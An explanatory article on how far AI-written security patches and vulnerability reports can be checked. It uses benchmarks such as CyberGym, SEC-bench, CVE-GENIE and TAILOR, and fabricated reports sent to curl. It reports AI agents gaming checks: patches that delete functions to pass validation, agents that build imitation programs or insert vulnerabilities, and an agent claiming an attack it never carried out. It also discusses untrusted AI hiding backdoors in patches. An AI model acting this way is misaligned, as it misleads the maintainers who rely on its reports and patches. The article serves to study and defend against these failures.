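# How far AI-written security patches and vulnerability reports can be checked

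## What has to be checked, and why some claims are easier to check than others

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break a security property, for example by reading memory they should not be able to reach. A patch is a code change meant to remove the flaw. Until recently, people did nearly all the work of finding vulnerabilities, reporting them to a program's maintainers, and writing patches. AI systems now do each of these jobs. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that patched 31 of 43 vulnerabilities without human intervention in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year competition that the US defence research agency DARPA held for autonomous security software.

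According to *AI verification bottleneck*, an essay by the security consultancy SRLabs, automated systems produce plausible security reports with little effort, while maintainers and security teams have to do the work of validating them. If checking a report or patch takes much less effort than writing one, maintainers can keep up, and they can even use work from systems they do not trust. If it takes about as much, faster production only adds to the backlog of unchecked reports and patches. Which case applies depends on the claim being checked.

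### A missing length check

A program that reads photographs might need to read the camera's name, which the file stores as one byte giving the name's length, followed by the name itself. The format allows names of up to 64 bytes, so the programmer reserves 64 bytes of memory and writes code that copies in as many bytes as the length byte specifies, but forgets to check that the length is 64 or less. If a file's length byte is 100, the program writes 36 bytes past the end of the reserved space, over whatever is stored there. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully may be able to make the program run the attacker's own code.

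Such a file is a proof of concept (PoC), an input or script that triggers the vulnerability. AIxCC calls this a proof of vulnerability. Overruns of this sort often cause no visible failure, so testers compile the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program and report errors such as out-of-bounds reads or writes. A tester without such a file can search for one by fuzzing, or running the program on a very large number of generated inputs to find any that make it fail. A small program called a harness feeds the inputs into the code being tested.

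Every test also needs an oracle, which is a way of deciding whether the program's behaviour on an input is right or wrong. A sanitizer is a good oracle for memory errors, but it can't detect that a program displays the wrong camera name. The maintainer who receives a report about the photograph reader has to make a broader judgement, called triage, about whether the flaw is real, new and relevant to security, and how severe it is.

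Now suppose an AI system proposes a one-line patch that rejects any file whose length byte is greater than 64. The PoC stops working. But the code stores the length as a signed number, so byte values from 128 to 255 become negative. A length of 200, for example, becomes −56, which passes the new check because it is less than 64. The copying routine then converts −56 to an enormous unsigned length. The patch is an incomplete fix because it blocks the known exploit but leaves another route to the same flaw.

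A second system might delete the code that reads camera names. That removes the overflow on every input, but it also removes a feature that users wanted. The project's tests will all pass if none of them checks the camera name.

According to Kim and colleagues, repair systems usually validate a patch in three steps: they compile the patched program, try to reproduce the vulnerability, and run the project's tests to see whether existing functions still work. A patch is plausible if it passes the automatic checks it was given, and correct if it removes the vulnerability on every input and leaves intended behaviour unchanged. Both patches above can be plausible, but neither is correct. *SoK* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 64 automated repair tools, draws the same distinction. It divides validation into static analysis, which examines the patched program without running it, and dynamic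 analysis, which runs it on the exploit and any available test cases.

Human fixes provide two more kinds of evidence. Developers often add a test with their fix that checks for the right behaviour on the crashing input, such as refusing the file with an error message. A PoC+ test like this checks more than whether the program crashes, and the patch that deletes the camera-name code would fail it. People can also compare a patch with a reference patch, which is a fix that people have accepted as right.

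### Four claims

Here P is the original program, P′ is the patched program and x is an input. A report and its patch together involve up to four claims.

| Claim | Written out | What a single input can do |
|---|---|---|
| The vulnerability exists | There is an input x on which P fails | Prove it |
| The patch removes the vulnerability | For every x, P′ does not fail this way | Refute it |
| The patch changes nothing else | For every legitimate x, P′(x) equals the intended output | Refute it |
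| The patch contains no hidden flaw | For every x, P′ breaks no security property that P respected, including those nobody wrote down | Refute it, if anyone finds the input |

Saghir (2026), in *The verification asymmetry*, notes that one example can prove the existential claim that a bug exists, but no example can prove the universal claim that all the bugs are gone. The file with a length byte of 100 proves that the photograph reader has a flaw, regardless of who supplied the file or why. Epp, a security practitioner, argues in *Winning the AI Cyber Race* that attackers benefit from such yes-or-no checks, such as whether an exploit worked, and that defenders often have none.

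The asymmetry reverses when a report is wrong. To show that a vulnerability does not exist, a maintainer has to show that P holds for every input, which is again a universal claim. A report without a PoC can therefore take far more work to refute than to write.

No finite set of tests settles the three claims about the patch. For any list of test inputs, there is a program that handles every input on the list correctly and fails on another. The signed-number patch, for example, passes every test whose length byte is below 128. Testing every possible input would take too long. There are about 18 quintillion possible inputs of just 8 bytes, and a machine running a million tests a second would need more than 580,000 years to try them all. A tester could catch the signed-number mistake by running the photograph reader on all 256 values of the length byte. But to conclude from those tests that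 no file can cause the overflow, the tester must also reason about the code to establish that nothing else in the file affects the copy.

The claim that the patch changes nothing else is also hard to check because it depends on what counts as "legitimate" and "intended". Suppose some cameras ignore the format and write names of 70 bytes, and the old program happened to show those photographs. A patch that rejects them follows the format but stops users from viewing photographs they could view before. Settling such cases requires a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge note that specifications are hard to write, that a proof guarantees only that the code matches the specification, and that some properties, including security against unknown attacks, are difficult or impossible to formalise.

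A backdoor is a flaw put in on purpose so that someone who knows of it can use it later. It is harder to rule out than a leftover flaw, because the person or system that wrote the patch chose where to put it. For example, the patch to the photograph reader could contain the right length check and also a line that turns off all checks when the camera's name is one particular string of 16 random bytes. The writer knows the string, but a fuzzer that guesses at random has one chance in about 3 × 10³⁸ of finding it per attempt. The defence against this sort of flaw therefore has to come from something other than running more inputs, such as reading the code, where a person may notice the line at once.

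### What Rice's theorem rules out

The theory of computation limits what any automatic checker can do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary program, whether it eventually halts. Rice's theorem extends this to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The same limit applies to security flaws. If the faulty copying routine is placed after an arbitrary piece of code, the overflow happens only if that code halts, so an algorithm that could always tell whether the overflow can happen would also solve the halting problem.

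In a short and much-discussed post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that anyone can write a program that halts, but no method can verify halting for every program. He argues that people believe checking is easier because they are thinking of problems in NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The claim that checking is easier within NP is, in his view, less impressive than it sounds, because the class is defined by easy checking.

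The theorem concerns methods that must work on all programs, so a maintainer may still be able to check one patch to one program. As several replies to Wentworth's post pointed out, a program with no loops or recursive calls obviously halts, and a reviewer can send back code that is too tangled to judge. One reply noted that "verification" can mean deciding whether a program computes a given function, which no algorithm can do in general, or checking a supplied proof that it does, which is easy. A maintainer can therefore require a proof with the patch, which leaves the harder work of finding the proof to the patch's producer.

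A checker can also err in only one direction. If it accepts a patch only when it finds a proof that the patch is safe, it never accepts an unsafe patch but sometimes rejects a safe one. Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is never wrong.

### Two errors and the base rate

A checker can accept wrong work or reject correct work. It is hard to keep both errors rare, though either is easy to avoid alone. For example, a maintainer who rejects everything never accepts a bad patch.

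Low error rates do not by themselves make accepted work trustworthy. What a user of accepted patches wants to know is the false discovery rate, the share of accepted items that are in fact wrong, and this depends on how much of the incoming work was right to begin with. Let p be that base rate of correct work, a the share of wrong items that the checker accepts, and r the share of right items that it rejects. Then

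false discovery rate = (1 − p) · a ÷ [ (1 − p) · a + p · (1 − r) ]

The fraction is the number of wrong items accepted divided by the number of all items accepted. In a hypothetical example, a checker that accepts 10 percent of wrong patches and rejects 5 percent of correct ones is given 1,000 patches.

| Right patches among the 1,000 | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | False discovery rate |
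|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 475 | 50 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 95 | 90 | 49% |
| 20 | 19 | 98 | 84% |

The checker is the same in every row. A maintainer can more or less rely on the patches it accepts when nine in ten of those submitted are right. If only one in ten is right, an accepted patch is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Lowering the false discovery rate to 5 percent in that case would require a checker that accepts only about one in every 180 wrong patches.

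Retrying raises the chance that a wrong patch will be accepted, because an AI system can keep producing patches until one passes. Suppose a vulnerability is beyond the system's ability, so that all its patches are wrong, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of acceptance. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 88 percent. Kim and colleagues met a related problem while building their system, which runs several AI agents and submits the first patch to pass validation. Some agents quickly produced patches that removed a function or returned early from it, and these counted as plausible in projects with few functional tests. When all the agents ran in parallel, these poor patches tended to pass first and be submitted, so the team gave priority to agents that were more likely to produce correct patches.

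The formula also treats a as a fixed number. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, which aren't designed to get past the checker. But a producer who knows the checker and wants to get a backdoor past it will submit only work that the checker accepts, so for that producer a is close to 1, regardless of its average over honest mistakes.

### The argument from checkability

Several people want AI systems to do large-scale security work soon. Brundage, in *Operation Patchlight*, proposes using frontier AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source code before attackers reach them. *Patching all security relevant open source software*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a plan in which AI companies' internal systems submit patches for every vulnerability they can find, as a precaution against an attempted AI takeover. That plan would have to rely on systems that may not be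 trustworthy. The usual argument for accepting this is that people can check the work, that checking takes less effort than doing the work, and that the checks catch errors before they do harm. If all three are true, an untrusted system can be useful because checkers will stop its bad work.

The general argument predates its use in security. Cook (2024) argues in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that unreliable generative AI may still be acceptable where verifying a solution is far easier than generating it. Cook's model case is factoring, where multiplying two 1,000-digit primes to confirm an answer takes a split second, while finding them from their product is practically impossible. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* applies similar reasoning to AI safety research, with more optimism about automating the parts that are easier to evaluate.

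People can clearly check a vulnerability report that comes with a working PoC, but it is much less clear that they can check a patch. One comment under Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) describes a buyer who receives a large piece of C code from a contractor and wants to know whether it does what was asked and whether it has security holes. Formal verification tools offer answers to both questions, but writing the formal specification can take as much work as writing the code, and a security expert would still distrust the assumptions behind the proof. The best reply from those who think people can check such work is that buyers can insist on small patches, plain style and a supporting argument, and refuse anything else. This works to the extent that bad patches look doubtful, but the faulty signed-number patch is one line long and looks fine.

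People disagree most about the premise that checking work is easier than producing it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Jan Leike called the idea that evaluation is easier than generation a very general principle in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he said that people are poor at finding all the bugs in a code base, but that when a language model points out a possible bug, they can judge it far more easily than they could have found it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists Sudoku puzzles and websites among the things that take long to produce and little time to check.

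Wentworth thinks this picture is badly wrong. He expects that most of the goods in his house have flaws he didn't notice when he bought them, because buyers who don't know what to look for can't reward makers for better work. In his view, delegated work also fails in ways that go unnoticed. Some commenters replied that the two camps are comparing different things. Writing one simple program is easier than judging every possible program, as Wentworth holds, but judging a program of a given complexity may still be easier than writing one of the same complexity, which is closer to the claim Christiano's argument depends on.

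In security, the dispute is about deliberately hidden flaws. A supporter of delegation in the earlier thread conceded that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to cover everything. But the commenter argued that a correct claim that a particular flaw exists is easy to verify, so a second AI system can search for flaws and people can judge what it finds. As evidence, the commenter cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which people write innocent-looking programs with hidden misbehaviour, and said that laypeople quickly recognise the trick once someone points it out.

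An opponent replied that nobody would notice the examples that are really hard to see, so not having seen them is weak evidence that they are rare. That objection has force, but software allows a direct test that partly answers it. Researchers can plant flaws and measure how many hours reviewers need to find them, and they can settle any argument about a claimed flaw by carrying out the attack. Another participant raised a harder problem for the delegation camp by asking where the cycle of finding and fixing ends. Each flaw that an AI system points out is easy to confirm, but at some stage the system reports that it has found no more, and that claim covers all the code and is as hard to check as before.

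Two writers on software doubt that checking AI-written code is easy. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, is less confident that AI systems will patch vulnerabilities as easily as they find them, because patching often requires more holistic testing and understanding. Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, argues that human code review worked because people wrote and reviewed code at similar speeds. AI assistants now produce plausible-looking code faster than people can read it, and such code is harder to review than code that is obviously wrong. He proposes that AI systems also review the code, which reduces the effort but raises the question of who checks the AI reviewer.

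Whether checks catch an error before it does harm depends on the kind of error. A false report wastes a maintainer's time. An incomplete fix goes out to users, who may think they are safe while attackers study the patch. A backdoor lets an attacker choose when to do damage. The defender of delegation in the earlier thread argued that a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough, as it is with fraud. This seems right for fraud committed by people who fear punishment, but it is more doubtful for software, where one surviving flaw may be all an attacker needs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes a contest in which the attacker can use any vulnerability that the defender has not found and fixed.

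Schneier notes that large organisations already test updates before installing them, because an update may break their systems. This delay gives some protection, but it leaves the old vulnerability open. He also considers the possibility that AI systems will find flaws well but patch them unreliably. Defenders could then put AI-powered intrusion detection in front of the vulnerable program to scan incoming data and block attacks. For the photograph reader, that would mean a filter that blocks files with a length byte above 64. The filter can make mistakes too, but an operator can switch it off without changing the program's code.

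## Confirming a vulnerability by reproducing it

A maintainer can rely on a PoC only after reproduction, which is security teams' term for running the PoC on the right program and seeing the failure that the report describes.

GraphicsMagick, an open-source image library, had a real flaw that closely resembles the one in the photograph reader. The library reads an animated format called MNG, which divides a file into chunks. For the chunk that starts a loop, the code read one byte for the loop's level and four more for the number of repetitions, but it checked only that the chunk was not empty. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent reproduced this flaw from a one-sentence description. The agent first made a file with an empty loop chunk, which the program skipped. It then made a 17-byte file with a one-byte loop chunk. The program read past the end of that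 chunk, and the sanitizer stopped it.

### From a report to a confirmed crash

To confirm the flaw, a maintainer first builds the version of GraphicsMagick that the report names, with a sanitizer, in a clean environment. This is usually a container, an isolated system that holds only what the program needs. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that even bugs with detailed instructions fail to reproduce more than half the time unless the compiler settings, library versions and operating system match exactly. Isolation also protects the maintainer, because a PoC is a file or script from a stranger. *SEC-bench* notes that researchers have found hundreds of malicious or fake PoCs on GitHub.

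The maintainer should also take the source code from the project and not from the reporter, because a real crash in an imitation or altered copy doesn't show that the software people use is vulnerable. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system of AI agents that reproduces known vulnerabilities. When an agent couldn't set up the real program, it sometimes wrote a simplified imitation and worked on that. The team also had to guard against agents adding a vulnerability to the code to make the exploit easier.

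The maintainer then runs the PoC and reads the sanitizer's report, which gives the type of error, the line of code where it happened and the chain of function calls that led there. For the one-byte chunk, the report should show a read past the end of a block of memory in the function that reads MNG files. A crash somewhere else would point to a different problem.

Running the PoC several more times, each from a fresh start, shows whether the failure occurs reliably. If it occurs only sometimes, it may depend on timing or on what was in memory, and a later run without a crash will be weak evidence that the bug is gone.

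Last, the maintainer runs the same file on a fixed version. The GraphicsMagick patch makes the program read the loop's settings only if the chunk has at least five bytes, so the file no longer causes a crash. Without this comparison, the maintainer could mistake an unrelated bug or a broken test setup for the reported flaw. A new report usually has no fixed version to compare with, but the maintainer can make a trial change that removes the supposed cause. If the program still crashes the same way, the report's explanation is wrong or incomplete.

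If a crash disappears after a patch, that is good but not conclusive evidence about its cause. For example, a patch might make the photograph reader reject every file with a camera name. If one of those files crashed the old version through a malformed date, the patch will stop that crash too, because the program never reaches the date. The sanitizer's report from the old version would show that the date caused the crash, so it is worth checking that report as well as whether the crash disappears.

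### CyberGym's two-version rule

CyberGym, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, uses the comparison of versions as its scoring rule. It contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, all of them memory-safety flaws or similar errors that sanitizers detect. The vulnerabilities came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service. In the main task, an agent receives a short description of a vulnerability and the code from just before the patch, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The input counts only if it causes a sanitizer crash in the pre-patch build but not in the post-patch build, so grading takes two runs of a program and no human judgement.

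The rule works best when each patch fixes one thing, so the team removed cases where the developers' notes described several fixes, but some noise remains. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst traced some of its failed cases to limits of the harness, PoCs that triggered a different bug, and descriptions that disagreed with the patch.

When the benchmark came out, the best result by an agent on the full set was 17.9 percent, with Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort reached 22.0 percent on a subset of 300 tasks. A summary page also titled *CyberGym* lists later scores of 51 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 67 percent for Opus 4.6 and 83 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, with one attempt per task. According to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, OpenAI later announced 85.6 percent for GPT-5.5-Cyber, compared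 with 83.8 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. depthfirst argues that differences near the top, such as between 90 and 95 percent, may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than real ability. In a newer benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), agents have to find the vulnerability, write the PoC and then patch the code. It covers 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects.

If, as these scores suggest, an AI system can usually turn a correct description of a memory error into a working PoC, maintainers can reasonably ask reporters who use such a system to include one. The benchmark is easier than real reporting in one respect, because every description in it concerns a real flaw. More detailed reports also make reproduction more likely. With GPT-4.1, one agent reproduced 3.5 percent of the vulnerabilities when given no description, 9.4 percent when given one, and 13.1 percent when also given the chain of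 function calls from the original crash.

The agents also found flaws they had not been asked to find. Across all the experiments, 759 of their inputs crashed the patched builds. Some of these crashes came from incomplete patches and others from unrelated flaws, and 35 of the inputs still crashed the latest version of the program. The team analysed the causes by hand, removed duplicates and was left with 9 previously unknown vulnerabilities, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

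Wang and colleagues then ran agents on the latest versions of 431 projects without giving them a description of any vulnerability. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, from which people confirmed 22 separate vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes and 7 vulnerabilities, 4 of which GPT-5 had also found. Together they found 25 different vulnerabilities, and the 9 found earlier bring the total to 34. Crashes could be detected automatically, but people still had to work out which ones shared a cause.

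### Faulty PoCs and automatic rebuilding

Many public reports lack a working PoC. Lee and colleagues cite research in which nearly 40 percent of disclosures lacked a working PoC or needed manual repair. In another study they cite, only 4.2 percent of 75,807 entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, had public exploit code within a year. In conference slides, Lee and colleagues point out three problems with a single report about the image program ImageMagick: a loose format, an incorrect or missing PoC, and an unexpected further vulnerability.

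SEC-bench tries to reproduce vulnerabilities automatically. It started with 898 candidates in C and C++ projects, all with sanitizer output. One AI agent built the program, a second found, repaired or wrote a proof of concept, and a third assembled a working fix. The first agent succeeded in 81.7 percent of cases, but the second succeeded in only 39.4 percent of the cases that reached it. For the PHP language interpreter, a large and complex program, the second agent succeeded in 9.7 percent of cases. All three stages succeeded for 200 cases, at an average cost of $0.87.

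Other teams have covered more kinds of software. CVE-GENIE worked on vulnerabilities in 29 programming languages. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates choosing an attack strategy from debugging the attack code. *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TAILOR, which handles web applications differently from other programs.

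| System | Vulnerabilities attempted | Reproduced | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench (Lee and colleagues) | 898 memory errors in C and C++ | 200 (22%), each with a fix | $0.87 |
| CVE-GENIE (Ullah and colleagues) | 841 of many kinds | 428 (51%) | $2.77 |
| Cve2PoC (Liu and colleagues) | 617 from two benchmarks | 82.9% on one, 54.3% on the other | Not given |
| TAILOR (He and colleagues) | 200, mostly in web applications | 112 (56%) | $2.79 |

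The success rates are not directly comparable, because the teams chose different cases. TAILOR's 200 cases include 79 that CVE-GENIE had failed to reproduce. Still, the systems cost far less than human work. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 43 security analysts spent more than 3,600 hours on 368 Linux vulnerabilities, or almost ten hours per vulnerability.

Most of the effort goes into getting the old program to run. Of TAILOR's 88 failures, 52 occurred while building the environment. This stage was also the main reason CVE-GENIE's results varied from run to run. Once someone has built and saved the environment, anyone else can repeat the test with almost no effort. He et al. therefore export the PoC and the evidence along with the container settings and, where possible, the stored data.

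A rebuilt environment must itself be checked, since a broken program can look vulnerable. *CVE-Factory* (2026) describes a system that requires two results before any fix is applied. The vulnerability test must fail, which indicates that the flaw is present, and the functional test must pass, which indicates that the program works. When the team ran expert-written fixes in its own environments, 96 percent passed its tests.

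### Flaws that do not crash

A website can show one customer's invoices to another without producing an error, so a sanitizer will not detect the flaw. To confirm a flaw like this, a tester sets up a test that can produce a particular result only if the attack succeeds, then checks for that result.

Suppose a report claims that a web server will send an attacker any file on its disk. The tester writes 16 newly generated random bytes into a file that the server should never send, then runs the PoC. If the PoC retrieves those bytes, the claim is true, because they are too long to guess. If the report claims that an attacker can run commands on the server, the tester can require the PoC to create a file there with a name and contents chosen just before the test.

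Some attacks leave no trace in the server's reply. For example, an attacker may be able to make a server send requests to other machines, including machines inside a company's private network. To test for this, the tester can set up a separate machine with a unique address and see whether the server contacts it. This contact is called an out-of-band callback. The tester should also check where the request came from, because a security product that opens every link it scans may contact the address too.

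Reproducing an access-control flaw requires two accounts. For example, the tester creates a private invoice with the first account and tries to read it with the second. The tester also needs to show that the second account is normally refused access, since otherwise the invoice may have been public.

TAILOR uses tests of this kind, and He and colleagues pair each one with a control that rules out normal behaviour.

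| Claimed effect | Evidence that it happened | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker runs code on the server | A unique marker appears in output, a file or the state of a process | The marker is not ordinary output or an echo of the request |
| The attacker reaches another user's data | The attacker's account reads or changes the victim's resource | The application denies the action under its normal policy |
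| The attacker's script runs in a browser | The page changes, a marker appears in the browser's console, or the script contacts a listening machine | The script's text merely appearing in the page does not count |
| The attacker makes an unauthorised change on the server | A protected value changes after the attack | The change did not happen earlier or through a permitted action |

Without the controls, an agent can report an attack it has not demonstrated. In one experiment, He and colleagues removed the part of TAILOR that prepares accounts and sessions. An agent then reported a successful request forgery, an attack in which a malicious web page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request. The agent had sent the request directly, without a browser.

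TAILOR's verifier rejected 5 of 85 claimed or unclaimed outcomes as false successes. The team replayed 51 claimed effects and reproduced 36. A failed replay may only mean that the first attack changed the application's data. But the system can accept a case on saved evidence alone, so its 56 percent success rate may include cases that a second run would not confirm.

CVE-GENIE instead has an AI agent write a new checking script for each vulnerability. For an application that let anyone delete datasets, the script first added a dataset with a known identifier. It then ran the PoC, which sent a deletion request without logging in, and confirmed that the dataset was gone from the database.

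These scripts can be wrong too. In one case, the Python library sqlparse, which reads database queries, fails with a recursion error on deeply nested brackets. The first checking script accepted any failed run whose output contained the word "RecursionError", which a PoC could print without triggering the vulnerability. After a second agent criticized this script, the new one checked that the installed version was vulnerable and that the error came from the library's own code. In a test on 15 vulnerabilities, removing the critic agents cut correct reproductions from 15 to 8, and Ullah and colleagues report a 47 percent increase in false ones.

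Even the improved script is better at catching honest mistakes than fraud. It prints a fixed phrase to signal success and runs the PoC inside its own process, so a reporter who knows the phrase could write a PoC that prints it. A maintainer who distrusts the reporter should use a new random secret for each run and isolate the PoC from the code that checks the result.

### A real crash that is not a vulnerability

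Suppose the photograph reader has a function that displays a camera's name. Its documentation requires the caller to end the name with a zero byte, the usual way to mark the end of text in C. An AI system writes a harness that passes the function eight letters with no zero byte. The function reads past the eighth letter because it finds no zero byte, and the sanitizer reports an out-of-bounds read.

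This crash passes every step of reproduction. It happens each time in a clean build, and the report names the right line. It also passes the two-version comparison, because the crash goes away if the maintainer changes the function to stop after a given number of bytes. But the photograph reader always adds the zero byte before calling this function, so no photograph can cause the crash, and the mistake is in the harness. The maintainer may still want the change as a precaution, but users don't need an urgent security update.

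To reach that conclusion, the maintainer has to read the documentation and examine every call to the function, which takes much longer than running the PoC. A library's maintainer can't see all the calls, because some are in other people's programs. It is better to ask the reporter for a PoC that uses the program's normal input, in this case a photograph that crashes the released program when someone opens it. If a caller omits the zero byte, such a photograph exists, and the reporter should produce it. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) lists dependence on fuzzing harnesses among the gaps in earlier benchmarks, including CyberGym.

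Whether a crash matters for security also depends on who can cause it. The sqlparse error is a nuisance if people use the library only to tidy up their own queries. If a web server reads queries from strangers and does not handle the error, an attacker may be able to interrupt the service. The CVE entry describes the error as a denial-of-service vulnerability, but the PoC by itself shows only that the library raises an error. A crash that only an administrator can cause may give an attacker no new power, since an administrator can usually stop the program anyway.

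Reproducing a flaw does not by itself show how severe it is. A memory error might only crash a program, or it might let an attacker take over the machine. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, measures how far an AI system can get in exploiting known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The highest of its five tiers is the ability to run any code. Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional human hints, reached that tier on 21 of 41 vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 on 2, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. A maintainer who had judged severity by what GPT-5.5 could do would have rated many of these flaws too low. A working exploit establishes a flaw's minimum severity, but failure to find one does not show that the flaw is minor. David Brumley of Bugcrowd warned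 in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) that the results might not apply to other targets, such as web applications.

### When reproduction fails

Some flaws are hard to reproduce even when the report is right. In a race condition, two parts of a program act at almost the same time, and the result depends on which goes first. If a PoC triggers the failure once in 1,000 runs on average, a tester who runs it 1,000 times still has a 37 percent chance of seeing nothing, and needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once. Comparing it with a fixed version takes just as many runs on that version, because a handful of runs without a crash would be likely on either one. A tester can add a pause to the program to make the harmful order more likely. This shows what happens in that order, but not how often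 an attacker could cause it.

Some cryptographic flaws are easier to reproduce than others. If a program accepts a single forged signature, its signature checking is broken, and CVE-GENIE reproduced 7 of 8 vulnerabilities in signature checking. Fully demonstrating that a cipher is too weak might take more computing power than the maintainer has, so the evidence is a mathematical argument about how much computation an attack would need. With a design flaw, the program may be doing exactly what its developers intended. Anyone can show that a website resets passwords for people who know a customer's date of birth, but whoever sets the site's security requirements has to decide whether that is acceptable.

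Other flaws need equipment the tester doesn't have. TAILOR runs in Linux containers, so it can't reproduce flaws that exist only on Windows, and it has no support for those that depend on phones or special hardware. CVE-GENIE reproduced only 6 of 34 vulnerabilities in desktop applications and 1 of 13 in blockchain and financial software. It couldn't operate a graphical interface, which many web attacks require.

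A failed reproduction is weak evidence against a report. CVE-GENIE failed to reproduce 413 published vulnerabilities. TAILOR's test set included 79 of these, and it later reproduced 34 of them. One CVE-GENIE run failed only because an agent had changed a setting that tells the system where to find programs, and a fresh attempt succeeded.

A vulnerability report can be right even if a system fails to reproduce it. Suppose half of incoming reports are right, and a system reproduces 51 percent of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. About a third of the reports it fails to reproduce are then right (0.5 × 0.49 ÷ [0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5]). A failed reproduction therefore gives the maintainer reason to ask the reporter for more, such as a complete container or the exact build settings, but not to tell users that the program is safe.

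Skilled people also fail to reproduce vulnerabilities. The Decoder reports that Mythos reproduced CVE-2024-0519, a V8 vulnerability. Human researchers had tried and failed to reproduce it for more than a year, according to ExploitBench co-author Seunghyun Lee.

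## Vulnerability reports that are plausible and wrong

A proof of concept protects a maintainer from a false report only if someone runs it. A reporter can send one that has never worked, along with a convincing account of the crash it is supposed to cause. The developers of curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, have received many reports like this. They publish reports after closing them, so anyone can examine the bad ones.

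### A fabricated report

In May 2025 curl received *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025) through HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for companies and software projects. The report described an attack on HTTP/3, the latest version of the protocol for fetching web pages, which carries several streams of data over one connection at once. The reporter claimed that a malicious server could declare two streams dependent on each other, which would corrupt curl's memory and perhaps let the attacker run code. The report included a patch that turned an existing Python library into the malicious server, a script to launch the attack, and output from a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows its memory.

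Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes a talk in which Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, said that the function named in the report did not exist and that the debugger session was fake. Purdy (2025), in *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting “AI slop” vulnerabilities*, reports that the server patch did not apply to the latest versions of the Python library. Stenberg's (2026) slide deck, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, goes through an example with the same faults and adds that the crash does not happen and that the reporter made up the contents of the processor's registers.

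| Part of the report | Cheap check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP/3 streams that depend on each other | Look them up in the protocol's standard | HTTP/2 had stream dependencies, but HTTP/3 does not |
| A crash in `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame` | Search the source code of curl and its libraries for the name | There is no such function |
| A patch that creates the malicious server | Apply it | It fails |
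| A debugger session | Type the same commands | The debugger can't find the function |
| A crash that fills a register with the letter A | Run the PoC on a clean build with a sanitizer | There is no crash |

The first three checks don't require a working copy of curl. The ngtcp2 library is real and curl can use it, so the function's name looks right, but the library handles the layer beneath HTTP/3.

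A careful reader could also find contradictions without running anything. The debugger session sets a breakpoint at the invented function, so a real debugger would have paused there before any crash, but the printed output shows no pause. The reporter's server uses a home-made certificate, but the debugger command leaves out the option that makes curl accept one, so curl should have refused the connection. The patch's header gives a count of nine new lines, but only five follow.

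These checks take minutes, but Stenberg said he was inexperienced with such reports at the time and wasted far too much time on this one. A maintainer who first searches for the function's name can stop almost at once, instead of possibly losing hours trying to understand the attack. Asking the submitter questions helped less. When curl's developers asked about the failed patch, the submitter gave an unrequested explanation of what a cyclic dependency is and never sent a working version.

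A PoC that runs can also fail to show a vulnerability in the reported software. In one week, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] September 19, 2025*, received two reports about curl whose reproduction code did not use curl.

### From invented reports to too many real ones

Stenberg calls careless AI-written reports "slop". They were rare at first. Posting as bagder, he counted 520 reports in the first six years of curl's bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities. Of these, 78 described confirmed vulnerabilities and 104 described other bugs. The rest, almost two-thirds, identified no real problem, but he had marked only 11 reports as slop.

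The number of fabricated reports then grew. In May 2025, after curl received four in one week, Stenberg announced that reporters would have to say whether they had used AI and that curl would ban anyone who sent slop. Willison (2025) quotes the announcement, in which Stenberg added that curl had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help. By November, bagder's (2025) public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, had 36 entries.

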